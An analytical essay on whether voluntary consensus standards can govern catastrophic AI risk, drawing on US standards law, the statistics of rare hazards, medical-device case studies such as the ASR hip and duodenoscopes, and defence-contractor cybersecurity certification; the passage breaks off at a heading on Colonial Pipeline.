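# Can voluntary consensus standards carry the weight of catastrophic AI risk?

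## How private standards come to do public work

A voluntary consensus standard is a technical standard that a private body writes through an open, balanced process. Nobody has to follow it unless a law, a contract or a court requires it. Thousands exist, covering products such as bolts, toys, batteries, locks and reactor vessels. Organisations such as ASTM International, UL and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) run the committees that write them. Committee members come from manufacturers, testing laboratories, customers and government agencies.

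In the United States, private standards supply many of the safety rules that the public probably credits to regulators. Federal law favors them over standards that agencies write themselves, and many safety regulations consist largely of a citation to a private document. Standards bodies are now drafting them for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models), and proposals such as the FRONTIER Act would give AI standards a place in law. Some of the risks these standards would address could kill many people in a single incident. There is a record to consult, because medical devices, cybersecurity, buildings, the power grid, offshore drilling, boilers and reactors have all relied on private standards to some degree.

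### What makes a standard a consensus standard

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal regulation, sets the working definition in a policy document called Circular A-119. In the current version, OMB (2016) lists five things that a standards body's process must have:

- Openness: interested parties can take part on equal terms, and the procedures are transparent.
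- Balance: a broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates.
- Due process: the body publishes its procedures, gives notice of meetings, allows time to study drafts, lets participants see each other's objections and has an impartial way of resolving them.
- Appeals: an impartial channel exists for complaints about procedure.
- Consensus: the participants reach general agreement, which need not be unanimous, after fair consideration of objections.

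The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit, oversees much of this. It accredits the procedures of the bodies that write standards, and audits them, but writes no standards itself. ANSI (2024) reported 235 accredited developers, and ANSI (2025) reported about 14,000 American National Standards, which are the standards it has approved. ANSI's current requirements (2025) give any party with a direct and material interest the right to state a position, have the committee consider it, and appeal. Developers may not impose undue financial barriers to participation.

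Balance is the requirement with numerical limits, and they are looser than one might expect. The historical test, according to ANSI (2021), was that no interest category could hold more than a third of the seats on a safety committee, or a majority on any other. ULSE (2025), the organisation that writes UL's standards, recently clarified after an audit that it requires no more than 50% from one interest and aims for 33%. Under a 50% ceiling, two categories with similar commercial interests can easily outvote everyone else. Balance also depends heavily on how the body draws the categories and who can afford to attend. OMB therefore tells agencies to look at fees and modes of participation, which can keep out small firms and public interest groups.

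All five requirements concern procedure. A committee could meet them all and still produce a weak standard, because general agreement tends to settle at a level that most members already find acceptable. The appeals process does not obviously help, because it is for procedural complaints, and a complaint that a standard is too lax is about substance. OMB treats the level of protection as a separate matter that an agency should weigh before adopting a standard.

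### What the law asks of federal agencies

The U.S. Congress turned an existing executive policy into a statutory duty with the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, which became law on March 7, 1996, despite the year in its title (Standards Engineering Society, *The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act*, 2006). Its operative part, section 12(d), requires agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out policy objectives that the agencies themselves determine. Agencies must also consult those bodies, and join in their work when this serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget. An agency may decline if using a consensus standard would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical", but its head must then send OMB an explanation, and OMB summarises these explanations for Congress every year.

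The Act's definition of a technical standard is broad enough to include "related management systems practices". It therefore covers management-system standards, which prescribe how an organisation should handle risk but do not limit how much risk may remain.

OMB defines "impractical" broadly. The term covers a standard that would be inadequate, ineffectual or inefficient, that would fail to serve the agency's needs, or that would be more burdensome or less useful than another one. An agency with a real objection can nearly always fit it under one of these grounds, though it has to do some paperwork. However many private standards agencies use, OMB also leaves them to decide how much risk is acceptable and what level of protection to require. In principle, then, the standards committee only works out how to meet a target the government has set. If no agency has set one, the committee either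 sets it by default or leaves it open.

OMB also says that an agency should not develop its own standard if a standards body will probably publish a suitable one in time, an instruction that matters for new technologies. The agency should instead join the committee, or at least follow its progress. This sensibly avoids duplicated work, but it can leave a field with no standard while the committee deliberates.

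The usual case for the preference rests on cost and trade. In *New Regulatory Policy Development*, Weiss, then an adviser to the Secretary of Commerce, explained that agencies save the cost of developing standards and suppliers don't have to meet one set for the world market and another for the government. OMB adds that the private sector has expertise that agencies would otherwise have to build. These reasons have little to do with rare disasters, and the Act does not distinguish standards for screw threads from standards for equipment that can explode.

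Agencies seem to follow the preference. *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Reczek, 2025) compiles reports from 23 agencies for fiscal 2024 and lists 83 government-unique standards used in place of consensus ones. A government-unique standard is one that a federal agency writes for its own use, outside the consensus process. Agencies added two that year and dropped none. The total excludes the Defense Department and NASA, which report separately by category.

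The figure of 83 counts only cases where an agency used a government standard when a similar private consensus standard existed, because agencies do not have to report a government standard if there is no such alternative. The figure also depends on how carefully each agency fills in the form. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's return, for example, gives a total of zero directly above a list of three.

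In each of those three refusals, the commission judged private standards against its own view of the hazard. It rejected a standard on lead in candle wicks as technically unsound and doubted that enough firms would comply. For bunk beds, it went beyond a 1996 ASTM standard to protect children better from entrapment. For the labels on button-battery packaging, it reviewed 14 existing standards and found that none of them on its own met the requirements Congress had written into a recent statute.

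### How a private standard gains force

The most direct route is incorporation by reference, in which an agency cites a specific edition of a private standard in a regulation, making the text as binding as if the agency had printed it in full. Federal rules in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations) require the agency to give the standard's title, date and edition, and to tell readers that the publication is a requirement. The publisher can keep its copyright, so people sometimes have to pay to read rules they must follow. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Standards Incorporated by Reference (SIBR) Database* holds 20,071 records covering 8,463 different standards. These figures somewhat overstate the role of consensus standards, because the database also includes government, industry and international standards.

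Recognition is less binding. The regulator accepts a standard as one way, but not the only way, to show that a product meets a requirement. A manufacturer with a better approach can show this by other means, though that usually takes more work.

The government can also write standards into its purchasing contracts. The Department of Defense has adopted 7,837 consensus standards, a count it considers only a partial measure of its use of them. In fiscal 2025 it cancelled 298 military-unique documents and replaced seven of them with consensus standards, so most of the cancellations had little to do with a switch to private standards. Agencies can also decline to use a private standard, as the General Services Administration does when it uses a federal specification for a mechanical combination lock instead of UL's standard.

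With a safe harbour, the legislature rewards firms that follow a given standard by giving them some protection from penalties or lawsuits. The quality of the standard matters most here, because a lax one takes away a remedy that injured people would otherwise have had.

Finally, a standard can matter in court even if no official has adopted it. In a negligence case, the question is whether the defendant took reasonable care, and either side may cite a published standard as evidence. Compliance usually helps the defendant but does not settle the case. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though most tug operators did not supply them. The judges thought a whole industry could lag behind what reasonable care required.

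None of these routes determines who checks compliance. Conformity assessment means showing that a product or organisation meets a standard. It ranges from laboratory testing and outside certification to self-attestation, in which the firm itself states that it complies. OMB expresses no preference among these methods and leaves the choice to each agency. Two standards with the same legal status can therefore differ greatly in how much anyone verifies compliance.

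### Why an old edition stays in force

Standards bodies revise their documents regularly, but a regulation that incorporates a standard covers only the edition that the Director of the Federal Register approved. Future revisions "are not included" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018). To move to a newer edition, the agency must publish notice of the change and amend its regulation (*1 C.F.R. § 51.11*).

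The freeze makes sense because, if a citation always pointed to the latest edition, a private committee could change federal law by a vote, without any official deciding or the public having a chance to object. But it also causes delay, because first the standards committee and then the agency must act on any lesson from an accident.

The delay can be very long. OSHA (2004), the federal workplace safety regulator, found about 200 consensus standards cited across its rules for general industry and maritime work. Many appeared in early rules, the vast majority of which OSHA had never updated. The issuing bodies had replaced or withdrawn most of the cited standards. Some of the standards were more than 60 years old, and many were out of print, so an employer could be legally required to follow a standard that its publisher no longer sold.

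Since 2016, OMB has called for agencies to review each incorporated standard every three to five years, or sooner if urgent safety matters or technological change require it. Weiss describes a faster procedure, the direct final rule, for uncontroversial updates, while contested ones need a proposal and public comment. An agency may keep the old edition, for instance because the new one would cost more than it is worth, but it should explain why. A five-year cycle looks slow for products that their makers replace every few months, though it may be tolerable for those whose design hardly changes.

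### Why rare, severe hazards are a harder test

Recent American AI laws and bills define catastrophic risk as, roughly, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. This threshold concerns only severity. The difficulty for standards comes when a severe hazard is also rare, because people can then learn little about it from experience.

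Standards committees are good at learning from frequent accidents. If a bunk bed design traps children, reports arrive, somebody investigates, and either the committee or the regulator tightens the rules. Rare hazards produce little of this feedback.

When accidents are rare, 30 years without one is only weak evidence that an industry's safety standard is strict. Suppose a hazard has a 1% chance of striking in any given year, independently of other years. The chance of 30 years without an accident is then 0.99^30, or about 74%. A standard ten times as protective, which cut the yearly chance to 0.1%, would raise that to 0.999^30, or about 97%. Someone who started out thinking the two yearly rates equally likely should, after 30 years without an accident, put just 57% on the lower one.

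The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the risk. After n years without an event, take the yearly chance p at which a record that clean would have come about only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the yearly chance is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Thirty clean years give a bound of about 10% a year, and a bound of 1% takes about 300 clean years. The approximation fails for very short records, where the equation has to be solved exactly. Three clean years are compatible with a yearly chance of up to 63%.

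Pooling data from many plants helps less than it seems to. A hundred plants running for 30 years supply 3,000 plant-years, which lowers the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.1% per plant per year. But the chance that at least one of the hundred fails in a given year could still be close to 10%. The calculation also assumes that plants fail independently and that the hazard stays constant. Copies of the same software share flaws, and the early record of a fast-changing technology is a poor guide to its later risk.

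Engineers can estimate the risk of a disaster without waiting for one. They test components to destruction, study near misses, and calculate how often several safeguards would fail together. If two barriers each fail once in a hundred demands, and fail independently, both fail once in ten thousand. This approach requires that people can test the parts separately and understand reasonably well how they interact. It is also in tension with OMB's advice to prefer performance standards, which state the required result and leave the method open. Such standards are of limited use when nobody can observe whether a firm has achieved the result.

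The threat of lawsuits also weakens when potential damage exceeds a firm's assets, because the firm cannot pay the excess. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company worth $200 million sells a product with a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $2 million, because it can lose no more than it is worth. A precaution that removed the hazard for $5 million a year would benefit society but lose the company money. Firms in this position therefore have little financial reason to vote for the stricter draft in a standards committee. The largest AI developers could pay a $1 billion judgment, but smaller firms could not, and a large enough disaster would exceed even the largest developers' assets.

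Four questions follow for any field that relies on private standards for public safety:

- Who writes the standard, and can the firms it governs outvote everyone else?
- How fast does it change, both in the committee and in the law that cites it?
- Who enforces it, with what checks and what penalties?
- What happens when the hazard is rare and severe, so that a clean record proves little and the firm responsible could not pay for the damage?

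## Medical devices: private standards inside a federal review

Most medical devices that could seriously hurt a patient need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before going on sale in the United States. The usual route is the 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows, often without a clinical trial, that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. The riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval, which normally requires clinical evidence. Much of the testing on both routes follows private standards, but a federal reviewer decides whether the device can be sold.

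### How FDA recognises a standard

In 1997, Congress gave FDA the power to recognise standards. Under the procedure in FDA's *Recognition and Withdrawal of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2020), anyone with an interest can ask for recognition by naming the standard, the devices it covers and the scientific or regulatory case for it. FDA has 60 days to decide whether to recognise all, part or none of the standard, and must give its reasons. It can refuse a standard that is scientifically unsound or technically unworkable, conflicts with existing rules, or impedes trade or innovation.

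An accepted standard gets a number and an entry in a public database, and manufacturers can cite it from then on. A formal notice in the Federal Register follows. Recognition has no public comment period, according to an FDA presentation, so it can be faster than incorporation by reference.

The list has grown from a little over 1,200 standards in July 2017 (Mezher, 2017, *CDRH Clarifies Process for Consensus Standard Recognition Requests*) to more than 1,700 now (In Compliance Magazine, *FDA Updates List of Recognized Consensus Standards*). Its coverage is uneven. FDA's latest changes, published in an August notice (*Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997*, 2026), added 35 standards that it had never recognised before. Thirty-one concern dentistry, including two for dental tweezers, and one concerns software. The law firm Epstein Becker Green had already concluded in *Unpacking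 Averages*, its analysis of the database as it stood in 2024, that FDA was giving software too little attention.

The dates in the August notice give a rough idea of the lag between a standard's publication and its recognition by FDA. The notice replaces older versions with new editions, including 13 international ones that list a month of publication, not counting amendments and one corrected reprint. Those 13 came out between five and 28 months before the notice, with a median of 14. The actual wait was somewhat shorter, because FDA enters standards in its database before it publishes the notice. A new edition of ISO 10993-1, the main standard for checking that a device's materials do not harm the body, came out in November 2025. FDA entered it in the database on 25 May 2026, three months before the notice, according to the consultancy Freyr Solutions' *United States Revises FDA Recognition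 for ISO 10993-1 Medical Device Standard*. FDA left the clause on estimating biological risk out of its recognition, citing a conflict.

When a standard is revised, FDA usually keeps accepting the old edition for a while. It sets each transition period by weighing the harm to health from delay against the difficulty of the change, and can skip the transition in an emergency. Transitions of around three years are common for major standards. FDA recognised the current edition of ISO 14971, on risk management, in December 2019, the month it came out, but accepted declarations of conformity to the 2007 edition until December 2022.

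A new edition of a standard does not affect the legal status of devices already on the market. FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018) even allows a device that relied on a withdrawn standard to serve as the predicate for a new device. The new device's own tests must normally meet the current edition, but it may still be compared with a device designed to an older one.

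### What the manufacturer declares, and what FDA still reviews

A manufacturer that follows a recognised standard can submit a declaration of conformity, a short signed document that identifies the device, the standard and its recognition number, any options chosen, and any limits on what the declaration covers. The firm can run the tests itself or hire a laboratory, but the tests must be finished before it submits the declaration. A firm that departs from the standard's requirements cannot declare conformity. It can still cite the standard, but it must explain the departure and supply the data.

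How much FDA then looks at depends on how precise the standard is:

- If the standard gives both a test method and a single set of pass marks, FDA generally does not ask for the results.
- If it gives only one of the two, the manufacturer adds a summary of its results and explains how it judged them.
- If it gives neither, the manufacturer sends a complete test report.

A declaration is a form of self-attestation, much like those that defence contractors have given about their cybersecurity, but FDA can check it. The agency can demand the underlying data at any time, and inspectors can see the records. A false declaration is illegal even if the error was unintentional, and the law treats the device as adulterated, which allows seizure and other penalties.

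The reviewer also has to decide whether the standard fits the device and covers everything that matters. A new device may raise a question that no committee has considered, or need animal or clinical data. According to the FDA presentation, clearance "seldom relies solely on following standards".

FDA has also begun to check testing laboratories, through a voluntary scheme. Accreditation bodies assess the laboratories, and FDA then accepts the laboratories' methods with fewer questions. FDA's *Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA) Annual Report Calendar Year 2025* counts 102 participating laboratories and 136 submissions that used them, up from 82 in 2024. Those 136 are still few compared with the 21,780 submissions of all kinds that the device center received in 2025, according to MedTech Dive, though many of those would not need such tests.

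By the end of 2025, FDA had audited four accredited laboratories. It had removed two from the scheme, and the other two cases were still open. Four is far too few to estimate how many laboratories fall short, and FDA may have chosen laboratories it already doubted. But all four had passed an outside assessment, so accreditation alone was evidently not enough.

### Three standards, and the risk they leave to the maker

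ISO 14971 applies to nearly every kind of device. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The manufacturer identifies the hazards in its device, estimates the risk from each, and compares the estimates with its own criteria for acceptable risk. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer should first try to design it out, then add protective features such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings to the user. The manufacturer must also judge the overall remaining risk, weigh it against the medical benefit where necessary, and keep collecting information once the device is in use.

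ISO 14971 expressly sets no acceptable level of risk, so two makers of similar infusion pumps could accept different chances of a fatal overdose and both conform. This makes it a management-system standard in the sense used earlier. FDA gives it as its example of a standard so general that a declaration of conformity must come with supporting documents.

IEC 60601-1, for medical electrical equipment, is much more concrete. In normal use, no more than 10 microamps may leak through a part that touches the heart, and no more than 50 if one protective measure fails. Other clauses cover insulation, heat and mechanical strength. A laboratory can measure these things and pass or fail the device. The maker still has some discretion, because it uses ISO 14971 to decide which functions count as "essential performance" and to handle hazards for which the standard sets no numerical limit.

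Software is harder to test in this way, so IEC 62304 sets requirements for how a firm develops and maintains it. The firm assigns the software to class A, B or C based on the harm it could contribute to, with C covering possible death or serious injury. Higher classes require more documentation and testing. The standard requires developers to assume, when choosing the class, that the software will fail, because nobody has a good way to calculate the chance. This is sensible, but a firm can still lower the class by adding a safeguard outside the software, and the standard sets no maximum rate of dangerous failures. IEC 62304 relies on ISO 14971 for risk management, so the firm again decides how much risk is acceptable.

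Experts from manufacturers do much of the writing of device standards, alongside people from test laboratories, hospitals, universities and government. On international committees, these participants represent national standards bodies, which cast the formal votes. Committees of the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which include industry, device users and regulators, develop the American position on many device standards.

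FDA takes a large part in this work. Its staff serve as technical experts and committee leaders, according to the FDA web page *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment*. An old list in FDA's *Annual Report*, archived in 2012, shows 308 primary liaisons from the device center to standards bodies. The same technical staff help the agency decide whether to recognise the finished standard, so they may judge a text that they or their colleagues helped write, although FDA policy is that a staff member's participation does not commit the agency to the result. On balance this looks like a strength, because a committee that wants recognition has good reason to listen to the person from FDA, and FDA has people who understand the compromises in the text.

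### The ASR hip: a good test of the wrong conditions

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold two versions of a metal-on-metal hip implant called the ASR. The ASR XL was a total hip replacement, and the other version capped the patient's own thigh bone. In both, the ball and cup were made of cobalt-chromium. The design was attractive because conventional plastic liners wear out, while a well-lubricated metal pair wears very slowly.

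Laboratories test artificial hips in simulators that load and rotate the joint as walking does. The main international wear standard, ISO 14242-1, specified a regular walking cycle repeated five million times, which represents roughly five years of use. The test held the cup at one favorable angle with the ball properly seated. Surgeons cannot always achieve that angle in patients, and the ball can slip slightly with each step. The ASR cup was also shallower than many rivals, which left less room for error. If the ball pressed on the rim, the thin film of fluid between the metal surfaces broke down. The joint then shed metal particles and ions that could destroy the surrounding tissue.

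Leslie and colleagues (2009), in *High Cup Angle and Microseparation Increase the Wear of Hip Surface Replacements*, reproduced these conditions in a simulator. Wear increased several-fold when they tilted the cup more steeply, and increased further when they also let the ball separate slightly from it. Laboratory testing could therefore detect the problem, but the usual test did not check for it.

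The American review did not require a clinical trial either. The FDA cleared the ASR XL in 2005 as substantially equivalent to earlier devices, called predicates. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the chain of predicates back through 95 devices and more than five decades. The chain included early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because too many failed.

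The problem showed up in joint registries, databases that record which implant each patient received and whether a surgeon later had to replace it, an operation called a revision. In 2007, Australia's registry reported higher than expected revision rates for the ASR. DePuy withdrew the product there in December 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010, by which time surgeons had implanted about 93,000. The recall followed data from the National Joint Registry for England and Wales showing that about 12% of the resurfacing devices and 13% of the ASR XL hips had needed revision within five years.

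Failure rates looked worse with longer follow-up. *Accelerating Failure Rate of the ASR Total Hip Replacement* (Langton et al., 2011) reported that, in a smaller group of British patients, 48.8% of the total hips had failed at six years, compared with 25% of the resurfacing devices. Those patients may not represent everyone who had the implant, but even the registry figures were several times the failure rate surgeons expected of a conventional hip.

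The standards changed slowly. ASTM published a guide to testing hips under harsher conditions in 2015, eight years after the Australian signal, and ISO added a test for loading at the rim of the cup in 2018, 11 years after the signal. In 2016, FDA began requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips, which ended their access to the 510(k) route. The recall protected future patients much sooner than any of these changes did.

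### Duodenoscopes: instructions that did not clean the device

A duodenoscope is a flexible tube that doctors pass through the mouth to treat blockages in the bile and pancreatic ducts. A small movable lever near its tip, called the elevator, steers instruments into the duct. Hospitals reuse the scopes because they are expensive. The scopes are too delicate for steam sterilisation, so staff clean them by hand and then soak or wash them in a strong disinfectant. The manufacturer writes the instructions for this process and tests them on deliberately soiled scopes.

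The elevator has crevices that a brush cannot easily reach. In one widely used model, Olympus had sealed the channel around the elevator's wire to keep fluid out. Dutch investigators studying an outbreak in 2012 found that contamination could get past the seal into a space hospital staff could not clean. They identified 30 patients with the same resistant bacterium, 22 of whom had undergone a procedure with one particular scope (Verfaillie et al., 2015).

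Illinois had an outbreak of a rare strain of drug-resistant *E. coli* the next year. Epstein, Hunter and colleagues, writing in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2014, identified 39 patients with the strain, 35 of whom had been exposed to duodenoscopes at a single hospital. The investigators found no lapses in cleaning, yet they recovered the strain from a scope that staff had cleaned and disinfected. After the hospital switched to gas sterilisation, they found no further cases.

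Rutala and Weber (2014), in *Gastrointestinal Endoscopes*, explained that the procedure had little margin of safety. A used scope may carry between 10^7 and 10^10 microorganisms. Cleaning reduces the number by a factor of 10^2 to 10^6, and disinfection by a further 10^4 to 10^6. At worst, the two steps together reduce it by a factor of only 10^6, so a scope that started with 10^10 microorganisms could still carry 10,000 after staff had done everything right.

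Reports to FDA increased only gradually. In 2013 and 2014 it received 75, covering about 135 US patients with possible transmission from these scopes. In February 2015 it warned hospitals that the scopes' design could impede cleaning. A 2016 report by minority staff of the Senate health committee counted at least 25 outbreaks worldwide between 2012 and early 2015, with at least 250 patients infected. The reporting system depended on manufacturers, which did not always report. In 2018 Olympus pleaded guilty to selling the scopes after failing to file required reports of infections, and agreed to pay $85 million.

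FDA had ordered the three manufacturers in 2015 to sample scopes in real hospitals. Interim results in 2019 showed that up to 5.4% of properly collected samples from cleaned scopes contained organisms of high concern, such as *E. coli*. FDA then urged hospitals to switch to partly or fully disposable scopes, which largely avoid the need to clean the most difficult places.

AAMI published the first edition of its endoscope-cleaning standard, ST91, in 2015. The 2021 revision, published nine years after the Dutch outbreak, identified duodenoscopes as high-risk and called for a cleanliness test after every manual cleaning. A better cleaning standard was only a partial solution, because the problem came from the shape of the device.

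### What made the feedback work

In both cases the harm happened often enough to measure. Suppose an ordinary hip has a 2% chance of revision within five years and a bad one has a 13% chance. A surgeon who implants ten bad hips should expect about one revision, but a surgeon who implants ten ordinary hips still has an 18% chance of at least one (1 − 0.98^10), so a single revision is weak evidence that the hip is bad. In a registry with 1,000 of each, we would expect 130 revisions of the bad hips and 20 of the ordinary ones, a difference that is very hard to attribute to chance.

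One patient's hip failure also did not cause another's, so DePuy could stop sales while most potential patients were still unharmed. Tens of thousands of people already had the implant, and they bore the consequences. A hazard that did most of its damage in one event would not have given anyone the chance to learn from early injuries and prevent most of the harm.

Somebody also had to connect the injury to the product. Registries did this for hip implants by recording the model. The United States had no working national joint registry when the ASR went on sale, and American regulators benefited from the Australian and British ones. With duodenoscopes, investigators matched bacteria from patients to bacteria from the scope. They were somewhat lucky that the strains were unusual, because an ordinary gut infection after the same procedure might well have been attributed to chance or to a complication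 of the patient's illness.

### Cybersecurity: a binding rule without a count of injuries

Networked devices do not fit this pattern well. Many copies share the same software, so a flaw may go unnoticed for years and then affect all of them in a day. If an attacker alters a device or shuts it down, a hospital may not be able to distinguish the result from an ordinary malfunction.

FDA first tried voluntary measures. In 2013 it recognised a group of cybersecurity standards (Gaffney, 2013, *New Device Standards Released, Including Many on Cybersecurity*). In non-binding guidance issued in 2014 and 2016, it asked manufacturers to consider security in design and to fix flaws after sale. But no statute expressly required them to do so, and FDA's authority over security came from its general powers over safety and effectiveness.

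Two events in 2017 exposed the weakness of this arrangement. WannaCry, malicious software that locks computers until the owner pays, disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England and reached some medical devices that ran on Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, but hospitals often cannot install a fix on a medical device until the device's manufacturer has tested it. In August, a recall covered about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States because someone nearby with the right equipment could have reprogrammed them. FDA knew of no patient harmed by such an attack, but patients had to visit a clinic for a security update.

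FDA said in 2018 that it would consider asking Congress for the power to require that manufacturers be able to patch their devices and provide an inventory of each device's software. Hospitals needed the inventory because they could not tell which devices contained a newly discovered flaw. Attacks on hospitals continued, and in December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the device statute.

The section applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could make them vulnerable to cyberattack. Since March 2023, a manufacturer seeking permission to sell one has had to submit a plan for finding and fixing flaws after sale, and an inventory of the software components, including open-source ones. It must also maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" of cybersecurity. It must release routine patches on a regular schedule, and fix flaws that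 could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks these things, and failing to maintain the required processes is illegal.

Private standards still fill in much of the detail, because the law does not specify how secure a device must be. FDA recognises several, including IEC 81001-5-1 on secure software development. These standards can also fall behind, as standards often do. In August 2026, FDA extended the transition period for version 3.1 of a common system for scoring software flaws, nearly three years after version 4.0 came out. Devices that FDA cleared before March 2023 can stay in use without meeting the new requirements, unless the maker changes them enough to need another review. Many hospitals will probably be running such devices for years.

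## Cybersecurity: from voluntary frameworks to audits

As with hospitals, one software flaw can expose many defence contractors, shops or pipeline companies at once. Most of these firms had less supervision than the FDA gives device makers. The government, or the card companies, published a document and largely took each firm's word that it complied. Outside checks tended to come after an audit or an attack.

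### Four documents and who writes them

People call all the well-known cybersecurity documents standards, but of the four below only ISO/IEC 27001 is a voluntary consensus standard.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted the Cybersecurity Framework in public workshops with industry after an executive order in 2013. The framework lists outcomes, such as knowing what equipment is on the network. Each organisation decides how far to pursue them, and there is no pass mark.

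NIST also writes Special Publication 800-171, for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Its security requirements are more specific. The edition now used for defence work has 110 of them, including a second login factor besides the password.

ISO/IEC 27001 is a management-system standard from an international committee, much like ISO 14971 for medical devices. The organisation assesses its own risks, chooses controls, and justifies leaving out any of the 93 controls on the standard's list. An accredited auditor can certify that the management system exists and operates.

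Five card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, founded the council that writes PCI DSS, the security standard for payment cards. Merchants and banks comment on drafts, but the networks control the process. They enforce the standard by contract, fining a merchant's bank, which usually passes the fine on to the merchant. The largest merchants need an outside assessment every year, while small ones mostly fill in a questionnaire.

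| Document | Main editions | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | Feb 2014, Apr 2018, Feb 2024 | 4 years 2 months; 5 years 10 months |
| SP 800-171 | Jun 2015, Dec 2016, Feb 2020, May 2024 | 1 year 6 months; 3 years 2 months; 4 years 3 months |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Oct 2005, Oct 2013, Oct 2022 | 8 years; 9 years |
| PCI DSS | Dec 2004, Oct 2010, Nov 2013, Mar 2022 | 5 years 10 months; 3 years 1 month; 8 years 4 months |

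In each case the latest interval is the longest. The card council also issues smaller revisions (in 2006, 2008, 2015, 2016, 2018 and 2024), which can be quick. In October 2014 Google researchers published an attack on SSL, an old protocol for encrypting web traffic. Six months later the council revised PCI DSS to rule out SSL. But merchants had until June 2016 to remove it, and the council then extended the deadline to June 2018, more than three years after the revision.

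### Defence contractors: from self-attestation to a suspended audit

The Pentagon buys from about 200,000 companies. Since 2016, its contracts have required companies that hold controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings of weapons, to follow SP 800-171. They had until the end of 2017 to implement it fully. For years, the Pentagon mostly relied on the companies to report whether they had done so.

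Audits suggested that many contractors had not implemented the requirements. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors did not implement them consistently. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, recounts a 2022 review that found all ten research contractors it examined in violation. Ten firms are a small sample, and a violation can be minor. Still, if 80% of such contractors had been fully compliant, the chance of finding violations at all ten firms in a random sample would have been about one in ten million.

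A contractor's self-reported cybersecurity score can be far from the truth. The Pentagon's scoring method starts at 110 and subtracts one, three or five points for most unmet requirements, down to a minimum of −203. In January 2021 the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104. A consultant it hired put the score at −142 in July 2022, but the company did not correct its report until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. It settled with the Justice Department for $4.6 million in 2025. The law against false claims gives self-attestation some force, but the government can enforce it only after learning that a claim is false.

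Congress had told the Pentagon in 2019 to build something more consistent. The result, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), adds few security requirements and mainly changes who checks them:

- Level 1 covers routine contract information. The company assesses itself each year against 15 basic requirements.
- Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information and all 110 requirements. A private assessor checks the company every three years if the information is defence-related, and other companies assess themselves.
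- Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most sensitive programmes, and government assessors do the checking.

The Pentagon launched a first version in 2020, simplified it after complaints about cost, and finished the main rule in October 2024. It began including self-assessments under the new scheme in contracts on 10 November 2025, almost six years after Congress acted. Private certification was to follow in November 2026, government reviews for Level 3 in November 2027, and full coverage in November 2028.

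There were too few assessors. CSIS counts 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025. The Pentagon estimated in its 2024 rule that about 76,600 companies would eventually need a private assessment. On a three-year cycle, that is roughly 25,500 assessments a year, or 277 for each organisation, more than one every working day. GAO warned in March 2026 that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage, and that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme.

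On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended private certification four months before it was due. According to the law firm Troutman (2026), the announcement cited "prohibitive compliance costs" and a severe shortage of assessors. The Small Business Administration put the cost for a small firm at up to $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment. If those two figures are comparable, a firm that assessed itself would still bear about two-thirds of the cost. Much of that remainder presumably pays for security that the contracts had required since 2017. The Pentagon estimated that a small firm's outside assessment would cost about $102,000, of which the assessor would receive $31,000.

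For now, the Pentagon enforces the rules through self-assessments and selected government assessments, still using the 2020 edition of SP 800-171. Its contract clause had required whichever edition was current when it invited bids, but in May 2024, days before NIST published a new edition, the Pentagon fixed the clause to the 2020 text. The department chose the same freeze that incorporation by reference produces, to give contractors a stable target.

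SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that the review drew more than 1,100 responses and that over half supported the pause. Most presumably came from firms that would bear the cost. The Coalition (2026), a contractors' association, backed the pause because of the lack of assessors. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has its own interest, replied that self-attestation had already failed. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme.

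Large contractors still put some pressure on suppliers to get certified, and often demand Level 2 even from some that hold no sensitive information. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to a survey by Redspin, an assessment firm, still held or sought Level 2 certification. Companies that answer an assessor's survey are probably keener on assessment than the average supplier.

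The Pentagon's chief information officer also wants CMMC to rely less on assessments at a single point in time. The criticism is fair, because a certificate lasts three years and a network can change the week after the assessor leaves. But that is a reason to check more, and the pause has so far led to less checking.

### Colonial Pipeline: binding rules within three weeks

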